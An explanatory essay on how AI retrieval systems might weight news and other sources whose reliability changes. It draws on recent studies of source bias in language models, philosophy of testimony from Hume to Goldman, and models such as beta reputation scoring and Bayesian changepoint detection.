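# How AI systems should track sources whose reliability changes over time

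## What it means for a source to be reliable, and how that changes

AI systems that answer questions about the world depend on sources such as newspapers, government agencies, websites, individual experts, databases and other AI models. Some sources are right more often than others, and a source's accuracy can change from year to year. A system that gives every source the same weight will repeat the errors of the worst ones, and one that starts with good weights but never revises them will still rely on a newspaper years after its fact-checkers have left. Tracking source reliability means weighting each source by how often it is right and updating that weight as its accuracy changes.

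A source is whoever or whatever a claim comes from, and where one source ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that shop, look for hotels and search for papers, defines a source as the web domain in an item's address. This definition makes sources easy to count, but it is coarse, because a newspaper's domain may carry staff reporting, press-agency copy and readers' comments, which do not deserve the same weight.

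Reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind, in a given period, are true. Suppose a regional newspaper gets 97% of its reports on council votes right and 60% of its reports on new medicines. Its overall accuracy depends mostly on how many of each it prints, so that figure is of little use to someone asking about a medicine. English Wikipedia's editors rate disputed sources, and they sometimes give one outlet separate ratings for separate subjects or years.

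People judge credibility by topic too. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Language models show some of the same sensitivity. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models picking seminar readings chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision. Changes in a source's reliability over time are harder to detect, because its name stays the same while its staff changes.

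The usual evidence for a source's reliability is its track record, meaning the results of checking its past claims. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose readings can eventually be compared with the definite outcome. Most claims in the news are never checked so conclusively, and a short record leaves much uncertainty. If a source was right on 8 of 10 checked claims, its true reliability could plausibly lie between about 49% and 94% (a 95% confidence interval). With 80 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. But if those 100 checks took five years to collect, a newspaper may have become less reliable in that time, and its average over the whole period would then overstate its current reliability.

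Checkers also have to score each claim against the facts at the time it was published. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its number of provinces from 63 to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses this reform to test language models. A page from May 2025 that gives the number as 63 was correct and counts in its publisher's favour, but a publisher that still gave 63 as the current number a year later would be wrong.

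### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 on a claim mean that it is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 75%. The rule then reads:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The weight a report deserves is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

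A source might answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge will close tomorrow, correctly 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The chance that it reports a closure is then 80% if the bridge is going to close and 20% if it is not, so its report of a closure multiplies a reader's odds by 80/20, or 4. A reader who started at even odds ends at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A reader who thought a closure only 10% likely, or 1 to 9, ends at 4 to 9, or about 31%, so even a fairly good source does not make an unlikely claim likely on its own. A source that is right 50% of the time multiplies the odds by 50/50, or 1, which leaves them unchanged.

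If a source's reliability falls from 80% to 60%, its likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. A reader who starts at even odds and still multiplies by the outdated ratio of 4 will be 80% confident when 60% is warranted.

Bias is different from unreliability. A union newsletter that prints only factory accidents, and reports each one correctly, is reliable claim by claim but a poor guide to how safe factories are. A source can also be biased in the errors it makes. For example, a government daily might report success for 95% of the programmes that succeed and 60% of those that fail, and report failure for the rest. Its report of a success is weak evidence, because it is only about 1.6 times as probable when the programme succeeded (95%) as when it failed (60%). Its report of a failure is much stronger evidence, because it is eight times as probable when the programme failed (40%) as when it succeeded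 (5%). An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference, and a system that dismissed the newspaper as biased would lose its most informative reports.

Popularity is a poor measure of reliability. Circulation and follower counts measure how many people pay attention to a source, and a source can keep its audience after its quality declines. Even so, Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested tended to side with the newspaper with higher circulation or the account with more followers. Khan and colleagues found more mixed results, with some models favouring sources with more followers and others favouring those with fewer.

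### How reliability changes

Drift is a gradual change in reliability. For example, if a consumer magazine cuts one fact-checker a year, the share of its product test results that are accurate might fall from 95% to 80% over six years, even though each issue looks much like the one before it.

A change point is the moment when a source's reliability shifts abruptly. For example, a new owner might buy a local weather site on March 1 and replace its forecasters with automatically generated text, as buyers of some real news sites have done. The site's earlier track record reflects the work of the old forecasters, so it is no longer evidence of how reliable the site is. When reliability drifts gradually instead, last year's record still has some value, and an AI system has to estimate how much.

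Capture occurs when an owner, government or interest whose aims conflict with accuracy takes control of a source and its name stays the same. Suppose a ministry takes over a national statistics office and begins to adjust the inflation figures, but not the figures for births or rainfall. Anyone who checks the rainfall figures will find nothing wrong, and the office's decades of honest work will make the false inflation figures more believable. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but caution that interested parties can capture and lobby these institutions.

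Circular citation occurs when several sources seem to confirm a claim but took it from one another. A travel blog guesses that a lighthouse dates from 1846. A newspaper repeats the year, an online encyclopedia cites the newspaper, and the blog then adds a reference to the encyclopedia. A reader who treats these as three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplies the odds by 64, even though all three rest on the blog's original guess.

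### Where an AI system's trust sits

An AI system's trust in a source is, for practical purposes, the effect that the source's identity has on the system's answers. This effect can come from habits the language model learned in training, from how a search ranks the documents it returns, and from how the model reads those documents.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program retrieves documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes the standard version. A small neural network turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and does the same with the user's question. An index then finds the documents whose lists are closest to the question's, and the program passes the top few (five in the paper's tests)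 to the language model along with the question. Because this ranking measures only similarity, a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post about the same illness can get nearly the same score.

Before a model runs any search, it has been trained on a great deal of text about who is believable. Schuster and colleagues say that models pick up human credibility judgments from this text, but warn against treating the models as beings with preferences of their own. Later training can also teach a model to favour particular sources. Song and colleagues did this deliberately by training agents on choices where the better of two items came more often from one source, and the agents learned to favour that source.

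These habits become outdated because training data ends on a fixed date. OpenAI's developer page for one of its recent models, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. The page for the same model on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a launch date of September 8. If a newspaper changed owners in June, the model's training was already out of date about that newspaper at launch. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that updating large models through further training is often impractical and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new material damages what the model had learned before.

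A model's knowledge can also decline in stages before its declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a change-point algorithm to find the event dates at which the answers got worse. For Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025 with a declared cutoff of January 2025, the average score (out of 2) dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 for events from February 2023 and to 0.05 for events from December 2024. The researchers suggest that the model's training only partly covered the period between those dates. However, its refusals to answer rose at the same points, so some of the drop may come from training it to refuse questions about recent events.

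Even a change that is in the training data may have little effect on a model's answers. Phan and Nguyen probed 67 models on Vietnam's provincial reform and found at least 20 that knew of it. Asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 named only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question recovered the new answer, up to 100% of the time for the best models. Phan and Nguyen did not measure training data, but they suggest that the old map may dominate because much more text describes it. Their test was about provinces, but a newspaper with a century of good reputation and six months under a bad owner would leave a similar imbalance in the text, and a model would probably err in the same direction.

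When a system ranks documents, trust can be a number in a table, which an operator can change without touching the model. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity score by a weight for its type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.80 then scores 0.40 and ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.60, which scores 0.54. The weights are the researchers' assumptions about health information. Because each weight applies to a whole type of source, the captured statistics office would keep its 0.90 until someone gave it a separate entry.

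A finer-grained design scores each source separately. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that keeps a running reliability score for every source, adjusts it according to users' feedback on the answers, and uses it in the ranking. Such a score can track changes in a source's reliability, but it can also adjust too slowly. Because the score is cumulative, a source with a long good record would need a great many errors to lose its high ranking unless the designers discount old feedback.

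**Reading.** In the final step, the model processes the documents in its input, which often include names and addresses and may conflict. This step can stay current because the system assembles the input afresh for every question and can include today's documents, their dates, or a note that a newspaper has a new owner. But the model still processes that input with tendencies it learned in training. Khan and colleagues instructed models to disregard their source preferences, largely without effect. Song and colleagues had more success with a prompt that countered preconceptions about sources, and also by supplying information that the documents had left out. The two teams used different models and tasks, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but an operator should not assume that an instruction in the prompt will override what the model learned in training.

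Models can give outdated answers even when they are given current documents. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the reform side by side. Seven small models without prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, and labelling each passage with its date reduced these rates by at most 4 percentage points. Five models with prior knowledge of it gave outdated answers 0–5% of the time, although they also differed from the small models in size or developer.

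To keep its trust in sources current, an AI system has to weight each report by the source's record on that topic, without counting copies as confirmation. It has to update those weights quickly enough to reflect a newspaper's sale, but slowly enough not to drop a good newspaper over one bad week. It also has to explain the weights to users, who otherwise see only a confident answer with a link. Somebody also has to decide who judges the sources, because a ministry that has captured its own statistics office has an interest in whether government sources are scored at 0.90.

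## Philosophical arguments about when to trust what others say

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people tell one another as fact, from evidence in court to directions to the station. Since the eighteenth century they have argued about what entitles a hearer to believe it. Reductionists think a hearer needs positive evidence of the speaker's reliability, so believing testimony is a case of ordinary reasoning from observation. Non-reductionists think a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless the hearer has a reason for doubt.

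Each of these positions implies a rule for sources whose reliability changes, though most of the writers did not have such sources in mind. To compare the rules, suppose that the owner of a regional newspaper with a good twenty-year record sold it yesterday, without any announcement, to someone who runs a chemical works upstream of the town. Today's edition looks the same as usual and reports that the town's drinking water is safe. Should a reader, or an AI system answering a question about the water, believe it?

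### Requiring evidence of reliability

David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), argued that people believe witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. He said belief should be proportional to that experience. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other justify only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred cases with one exception justify a fairly strong one.

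Applied to sources, this means counting how often each one has been right and wrong. But Hume's count gives old and recent reports equal weight. If the newspaper had printed 5,000 correct reports and 250 wrong ones before the sale, fifty false reports in a row afterwards would lower its score only from 95.2% to 94.3%. However, Hume also listed circumstances that make a witness suspect, including an interest in what the witness affirms. Such an interest can arise in a day, and a reader who knew about the chemical works could doubt the water report immediately, without waiting for errors to accumulate.

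Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a more modest reductionism. She concedes that nobody can check testimony as a whole without relying on other testimony, but argues that a hearer only needs evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. Fricker defines a trustworthy speaker as one who is sincere and competent on the matter, meaning that if the speaker sincerely asserted the claim on this occasion, it would be true. Because the definition applies to a single occasion, a good record is only evidence that a source is trustworthy today, and in Fricker's view it is not the best kind.

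The best basis for trusting a speaker is a theory that explains why she says what she says. Fricker thinks we should follow the theory when it conflicts with the speaker's record. In a footnote she applies this to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from the farmer every morning until the morning when he wrings its neck. The farmer had a perfect record of feeding the chicken, but his reason for feeding it suggested that he would eventually kill it. For a newspaper, the theory would cover who pays the reporters, who checks their copy and what happens to them when they get something wrong. This suggests that storing the reasons why a source has been accurate is better than counting how often it has been. A system should lower the source's weight when those reasons disappear, even if no one has found an error.

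One objection to reductionism is that it demands evidence nobody has. Any newspaper might have changed hands this morning, and a reader who needs proof that it didn't will never believe a newspaper again. Fricker requires less evidence than that. She allows hearers to assume sincerity as long as they watch for signs of insincerity, and to assume competence on everyday matters such as what the speaker had for breakfast. Hearers need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities only on harder subjects, such as water chemistry.

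A reductionist can also use evidence about how often newspapers are sold. Suppose that 2% of local newspapers are sold each year, and that their accuracy then falls from 95% to 60%. A reader who confirmed the ownership a year ago should now expect an accuracy of about 94.3%, and one who confirmed it five years ago about 91.6%. Old evidence therefore loses its value gradually, and the reader can go on believing newspapers. This reader will also believe the report about the water if it is false. No rule can help a reader detect a change that has left no trace, so the useful comparison is how soon each rule lets the reader respond once there are traces.

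### Trusting until a reason for doubt appears

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid held that people are born with two matching tendencies, to speak the truth and to believe what they hear (*The Philosophy of Reid*, a later collection that includes his 1764 *Inquiry*). Reid argued that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children and grow with age, whereas children in fact believe everything and learn from experience to doubt. He added that most people could not find reasons to believe even a thousandth of what others tell them.

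This is good evidence about where trust comes from, but weaker evidence that trust is justified. To justify trust, Reid appealed to a benevolent Creator and observed that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. Neither argument gives us much reason to trust a website whose operator generates articles to sell advertising.

C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) attacks Hume more directly. Most people have personally checked very few reports, so when Hume appeals to "our" observation that witnesses tend to be right, he is relying mostly on what other people say they observed. Coady also imagines a community whose reports never match the facts. He argues that a visitor could not learn its language, because nothing would show what the words meant, and so having a language at all requires some general connection between assertion and truth. This may be right about testimony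 in general, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular newspaper is reliable, since readers can still understand a newspaper that has been captured.

Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) argues that a person may accept any intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge called this the Acceptance Principle. He reasoned that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that rational sources are normally a guide to truth. Language models can produce intelligible text for or against almost any claim, which weakens the first step if they are not rational and the second if they are.

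For a changing source, all of these views lead to the rule that a hearer should keep trusting until a defeater appears. A defeater is a reason that removes the justification for trusting a source, and it need not show that the source's claim is false. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes someone resting in a parked car with eyes closed, who hears a man call out the make and colour of each passing car. The listener then opens their eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold. Every description might still be correct, but the listener has lost the reason to accept them. News of the newspaper's sale would likewise remove the reader's reason to accept the water report. Without the news, the reader goes on trusting the newspaper until harm shows, perhaps when people fall ill.

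Non-reductionists can reply that hearers have a duty to stay alert for defeaters, such as signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. Fricker argues that this reply abandons their position, because a default right to trust is supposed to excuse hearers from checking, and a hearer who must constantly look for such signs is already checking. The hearer then only starts by assuming that the speaker is trustworthy and goes on to assess them, which is what Fricker herself proposes.

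In practice she seems to be right about familiar sources, which an alert non-reductionist and a follower of Fricker would treat almost identically. The disagreement matters more for unfamiliar sources. Suppose a website registered last week also reports on the water. Burge's principle lets the reader accept the report if nothing counts against it. On Fricker's view the reader should hold off, because they know nothing about the site's competence in water chemistry. An AI search system constantly meets new sites, and anyone who wants to mislead it can register more of them in an afternoon. Fricker's rule therefore looks much safer for such a system, though it will also make the system slow to use good new sources.

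Another problem is that the signs hearers are supposed to watch for may be unreliable. Fricker was thinking largely of conversation, where, on her account, a liar's manner often gives the lie away and a hearer can defend a belief by saying that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal". Michaelian (2010) objects that, according to psychological evidence, such monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a large review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. A newspaper will also usually seem normal after its owner changes. An AI system should therefore monitor tone much less than things that are likely to change when a source changes, such as the company register, the staff list and the rate of corrections.

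### Lackey's middle position

Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) draws on both sides. Palermos's *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition* describes her view that justification from testimony neither reduces to perception, memory and inference nor is completely independent of them. The hearer must have positive reasons for believing the speaker, and the speaker's statements must be reliable. Zimmerman's (2008) review of the book, also titled *Learning from Words*, explains that the speaker's beliefs need not be reliable. In Lackey's best-known example, a schoolteacher privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately, so her pupils still learn it from her. Similarly, a newspaper's reliability depends less on what its reporters privately believe than on what its owner lets them print.

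Under Lackey's conditions, the reader in the unannounced sale example had good reasons to believe the newspaper. But if the newspaper is no longer reliable, the reader has not learned that the water is safe, even if it is. People who test AI systems need to judge both a system's reasons for trusting a source and the source's reliability, because a system can follow a sound procedure and still repeat a falsehood, or reach a true answer through a source it had no good reason to trust.

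Lackey also counts doubts that a hearer ought to have, given the available evidence, as defeaters. If the sale was entered in a public company register yesterday, few people would blame a human reader for missing it this morning, but an AI system that can query the register in a second has less of an excuse. This may be the most useful idea in the debate for AI systems, since it makes the duty to check depend on how easy checking is.

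### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Default trust doesn't help when two sources contradict each other, which is the case Goldman examines. A novice hears two rival experts and cannot judge the subject independently. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. An AI system comparing the newspaper's report with a bulletin from a water laboratory is in a similar position, although it may have more knowledge of chemistry than the novice.

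Goldman thinks that track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence about experts. But a novice who cannot judge an expert's answers apparently cannot score them either. Goldman replies that many questions become easier to answer with time. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens and check who predicted it. Once novices have verified some experts this way, they can also place some trust in the people those experts train.

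By the same reasoning, a newspaper's track record is still evidence of its reliability after a sale to the extent that its editor and reporters stay and keep their independence. Likewise, credentials such as a press award from 2019 are evidence about the people who worked there then.

Agreement from other sources remains better evidence when a source's reliability changes, but only if those sources did their own checking. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers agree, they add no support to the guru's word, because they would have agreed whether or not the guru was right. If a newspaper reports on water quality, outlets that reprint its article add no support for the same reason. A laboratory that reaches the same conclusion from its own samples adds support that is worth the same whoever owns the newspaper.

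Goldman accepts that a novice often cannot assess experts' arguments directly. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and take this as a sign that the first has greater expertise. He warns that quick and polished replies can mislead, and language models have since made polished replies very easy to produce. But if the newspaper's article links to test results, those results remain useful evidence after the sale, provided that somebody can confirm they are genuine.

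The sale of a newspaper gives readers new evidence only about the owner's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 medical study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That gap doesn't prove distortion, since companies may choose to fund studies of the drugs they expect to do well. Even so, a reader who learns who bought the newspaper has a reason for caution before the new owner has any track record. Goldman notes that information about interests is often among the easiest for a novice to obtain.

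These criteria do not always work. Goldman admits that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up a witness's past predictions. Using the criteria well can also take expertise, for example in deciding which past predictions were hard enough to count. An AI system can look up far more than a juror can, but the less it understands a field, the more trouble it will have applying the criteria there.

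### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that communication could not have remained useful to humans if listeners had no protection against error and deceit, and that people therefore have psychological mechanisms for checking what they hear. Some of these mechanisms assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and others assess whether the message fits what the listener already believes. The paper compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them, but they pay some attention to everyone's path, and more when somebody looks careless. On this view, vigilance is compatible with trust, unless that trust is blind.

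When a newspaper is sold without announcement, checks on the source find nothing wrong, so checks on the message matter most. The first clue may well be a report that doesn't fit other evidence, such as a report of clean water in a week when dead fish are floating downstream. But these checks can go wrong when the listener's own beliefs are incomplete. Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. In Hume's view the prince reasoned justly, since nothing in his experience resembled it. But the accounts were true, and if the prince had also marked the travellers down as liars, he would have lost a good source because of a true report. Fricker recommends judging the claim separately from the speaker, so that the hearer weighs an implausible claim against the trust the speaker had already earned. That protects honest travellers, but a system that never lets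 strange reports count against a source would also be slow to notice that a newspaper had been captured. One workable compromise is to treat a surprising report as a reason to investigate the source, and to lower the source's weight only if the investigation finds an error or a change of control.

### Trust, reliance and machines

So far "trust" has meant believing what a source says, but many philosophers use the word for something more demanding. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished it from reliance with the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust, unlike mere reliance, leaves a person open to betrayal. Katherine Hawley argues in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that trusting people to do something means believing they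 have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. A newspaper that promises accuracy has such a commitment to its readers, so secretly selling it to an interested party looks like a betrayal of them. A thermometer has no commitments, so it can drift without betraying anyone.

It is doubtful that a machine can take part in this kind of trust. Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them, because the systems have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility. Ori Freiman, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), argues that standard theories of testimony assume a human speaker and need revision for conversational AI. Both mainly discuss people who listen to machines. Much less philosophy deals with machines as listeners, but Ryan's reasons seem to apply to them too. If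 a search system repeats a captured newspaper, it has relied on a bad source, but any betrayal is of the system's users, and it would be odd to say that the newspaper had betrayed the system itself.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will do its job, as a climber does with a rope. People can therefore trust objects as well as other people, and they have to trust some things because nobody has time to question everything. The account can be applied to an AI system without assuming that the system has attitudes, because it checks some inputs and accepts others unchecked. A system that accepts whatever comes from a list of approved domains, when nobody has reviewed the list since 2023, is doing something much like trusting unquestioningly. Users who never question the system then rely on that list without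 having seen it.

In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable when people place it in trustworthy agents and harmful when they misplace it. The aim is therefore well-placed trust, which surveys of how much people trust an institution do not measure. By this standard, an AI system that cites newspapers more often, or whose users report more confidence in its answers, has improved only if the newspapers deserve that trust.

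The arguments about evidence apply to machines better than those about betrayal, but not completely. Fricker says that hearers may assume sincerity only in communities where nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere. An AI system reading the open web may not be in such a community, so its designers would have to establish how often apparently sincere pages are honest before letting it assume sincerity.

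*Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, a conference talk handout by Antoni Diller (2010), offers a more Reidian design. He describes a line of AI programs, going back to the 1960s, with one component that absorbs information and another that tests beliefs and removes false ones. Diller thinks people work similarly, accepting assertions by default and learning exceptions over time.

Accepting first and testing later is dangerous when a system acts on a claim before testing it. But a machine could do the later testing better than a person, because people often forget where they heard something. If a system stored the source and date of every claim and learned of the newspaper's sale a month late, it could find everything it had accepted from the newspaper since the sale and check it again. This works for a database of documents, but not for what a language model absorbed in training, because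 no such record exists.

### When a low rating reflects prejudice

Hearers can also trust too little. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an Alabama jury in the 1930s disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. The jurors wrong Robinson by failing to treat him as someone who can know things and report them, and they also end up with a false belief about what happened.

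Source ratings can repeat this fault unintentionally. Suppose a community radio station broadcasts in a minority language and posts its reports on a blog. A system that weights sources by type, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's does, would give the station a blog's weight, which is lower than that of established news. If checkers find that the station and a regional newspaper were each right on 90 of 100 comparable claims, the gap in their weights does not reflect a difference in accuracy.

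Often no such record will exist. A system that ranks the station low will seldom retrieve its reports, so nobody checks them and the low rating stays. Checkers can also make the record unfair by marking a claim false whenever a better-known outlet contradicts it. They then record an error for the station if it reports that the water is polluted on the same day that the newspaper calls it safe. Operators can reduce both problems by checking a random sample of reports from low-rated sources and scoring them against primary evidence, such as the laboratory's results.

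## Mathematical models of a source whose reliability changes

Once checkers have scored some of a source's claims, a system must use the scores to estimate how reliable the source is today. Several mathematical models do this, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to old scores.

### Counting checks and forgetting them

The simplest is the beta model, named after the probability distribution behind it. It counts the checked claims that were right and those that were wrong, adds one to each count, and takes the share that is right:

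estimated reliability = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

The added ones represent ignorance at the start. A source with no record scores 1/2, and a source that was right on its only checked claim scores 2/3 instead of 1. The added ones matter less as checks accumulate.

Suppose a newspaper gets 190 of 200 checked claims right. Its score under the beta model is 191/202, or about 0.95. After the newspaper is sold, only 10 of the next 20 checked claims are right, with the errors spread evenly. The score falls only to 201/222, or about 0.905, although the newspaper's accuracy since the sale is 50%. As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) explain, the beta model assumes that each source has one fixed probability of success. On that assumption, the extra errors after the sale are mostly bad luck.

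*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a way to gradually discount old results in online markets, where buyers rate sellers whose behaviour may change. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies its existing counts of good and bad results by a forgetting factor, a number below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the latest result counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9 and the one before that as 0.81. These weights never add up to more than 10, so even a very long record carries only about as much weight as ten new results.

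With this factor, the newspaper's counts settle at about 9.5 right and 0.5 wrong before the sale, which gives a score of 10.5/12, or 0.875. Twenty checks after the sale, the counts are about 5.5 and 4.5 and the score is about 0.55. The table compares several forgetting factors on the same record. The last column shows how much the score falls if the newspaper makes one more error before the sale.

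| Forgetting factor | Score before the sale | Score 20 checks after | Fall after one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

A short memory makes the score respond quickly to change, but it also makes the score noisy and underrates a steady source. With a factor of 0.9, even a newspaper that never makes a mistake cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92. When Jøsang and Ismail simulated 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones, a shorter memory made the rating settle sooner but at a less extreme value. Even slight underrating matters, because a reliability of 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19, while 0.875 corresponds to only 7. Leaving out the added ones would remove most of the underrating, but a single error would then move the score even more.

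Designers also have to decide whether to forget per check or per month. If checkers look at a small newspaper twice a year, a memory of ten checks reaches back five years or more. Forgetting per month avoids relying on checks that old. It also moves the score of an unchecked source back towards 1/2, which seems right for a newspaper that nobody has examined since 2021.

Forgetting does little against a source that behaves well until the stakes are high. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The new owner of a newspaper could similarly keep the concert listings accurate and lie only about the chemical works, so that the recent record looked as good as the old one. A partial remedy, which Jøsang and Ismail suggest for transactions, is to give more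 weight to ratings when more money was at stake. For a newspaper, a check on a report about drinking water would count for more than a check on a concert date. Separate counts for each topic would also help, if somebody checks the topics in which the owner has an interest.

### Finding the change point

A forgetting factor discards old evidence at the same rate whether or not anything has happened to the source. Change-point detection instead keeps the old record until new results suggest a break. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give a method that works as the data arrive. (Fearnhead and Liu worked out the same idea independently, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), which applies it to choosing among options whose payoffs switch.)

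The method estimates the "run length", meaning the number of observations since the last change. A system using it to track a newspaper would keep a list of possible run lengths. Each has a probability and its own counts of right and wrong claims since the supposed change. When a new check arrives, the system does the following:

1. For each run length, it uses the counts to calculate how probable the new result was.
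2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by that figure, so that run lengths that predicted the result well gain ground.
3. It passes most of each product on to a run length one step longer. The rest goes to a run length of zero, which starts with empty counts. The share that goes to zero is the hazard rate, or the assumed chance of a change at any given check.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
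5. It estimates the newspaper's current reliability by averaging the estimates from all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

Adams and MacKay set the hazard rate at 1 in 250 in two of their examples. At this rate, the odds that the newspaper's reliability changed at the sale, rather than not at all, are 1 to 249 before any later claims are checked. Suppose that claims after the sale are alternately right and wrong. After ten checks, the results are about 527 times as likely if reliability changed at the sale as if it did not, so the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of a change. After twenty checks, the results are about 150,000 times as likely, and the odds are about 600 to 1. The estimate of the newspaper's reliability then depends almost entirely on the twenty checks since the sale, and it is 11/22, or 0.50.

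At first, this method adjusts no faster than a forgetting factor of 0.9. After ten checks in this example, their estimates are about 0.64 and 0.63. But this method didn't underrate the newspaper before the sale, when its estimate was about 0.95, and it drops the old record almost completely once the evidence for a change is strong.

The system could detect the change much faster if it knew about the sale. In Adams and MacKay's method, the hazard rate can depend only on the time since the last change, but a system that reads the company register could also raise the rate when a sale appears there. If the system put the probability of a change at 50% on that day, four checks with two errors would raise it to about 92%. This would put Elizabeth Fricker's advice into numbers, since the sale removes the reason to expect the old record to continue.

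The method assumes that the data before and after a change are unrelated. That assumption is too strong for a newspaper that keeps its editor and half its reporters after a sale. The method also suits abrupt changes better than drift, because a magazine that loses one fact-checker a year has no single break to find. Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements of rock from a drilled well, stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. The drilling data alone contained 4,050 measurements, but checkers might score only five of a newspaper's claims a year. At that rate, the ten checks in the example above would take two years.

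### Learning how fast a source changes

Someone has to choose the forgetting factor or hazard rate in advance, and the right choice depends on how often the source changes, which is usually unknown. Some models also estimate that frequency from the data.

They build on a simple rule from the psychology of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

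A right claim counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single wrong claim lowers an estimate of 0.95 to 0.855. Apart from the added 1s, this rule is the same as using a forgetting factor of 0.9. Because the learning rate is fixed, the rule responds to an error in the same way whether the source has been steady for years or has changed three times this month.

The hierarchical Gaussian filter lets the learning rate vary. When a person uses it to follow an adviser, it has three levels, from lowest to highest: whether the current advice is accurate, the adviser's present tendency to give accurate advice, and volatility, which is how quickly that tendency is changing. An unexpected result shifts the estimate of the adviser's tendency. If that estimate keeps shifting by more than the model predicted, the estimate of volatility rises, and later results have a larger effect.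 When the shifts become small, the learning rate falls again, and a single error makes little difference.

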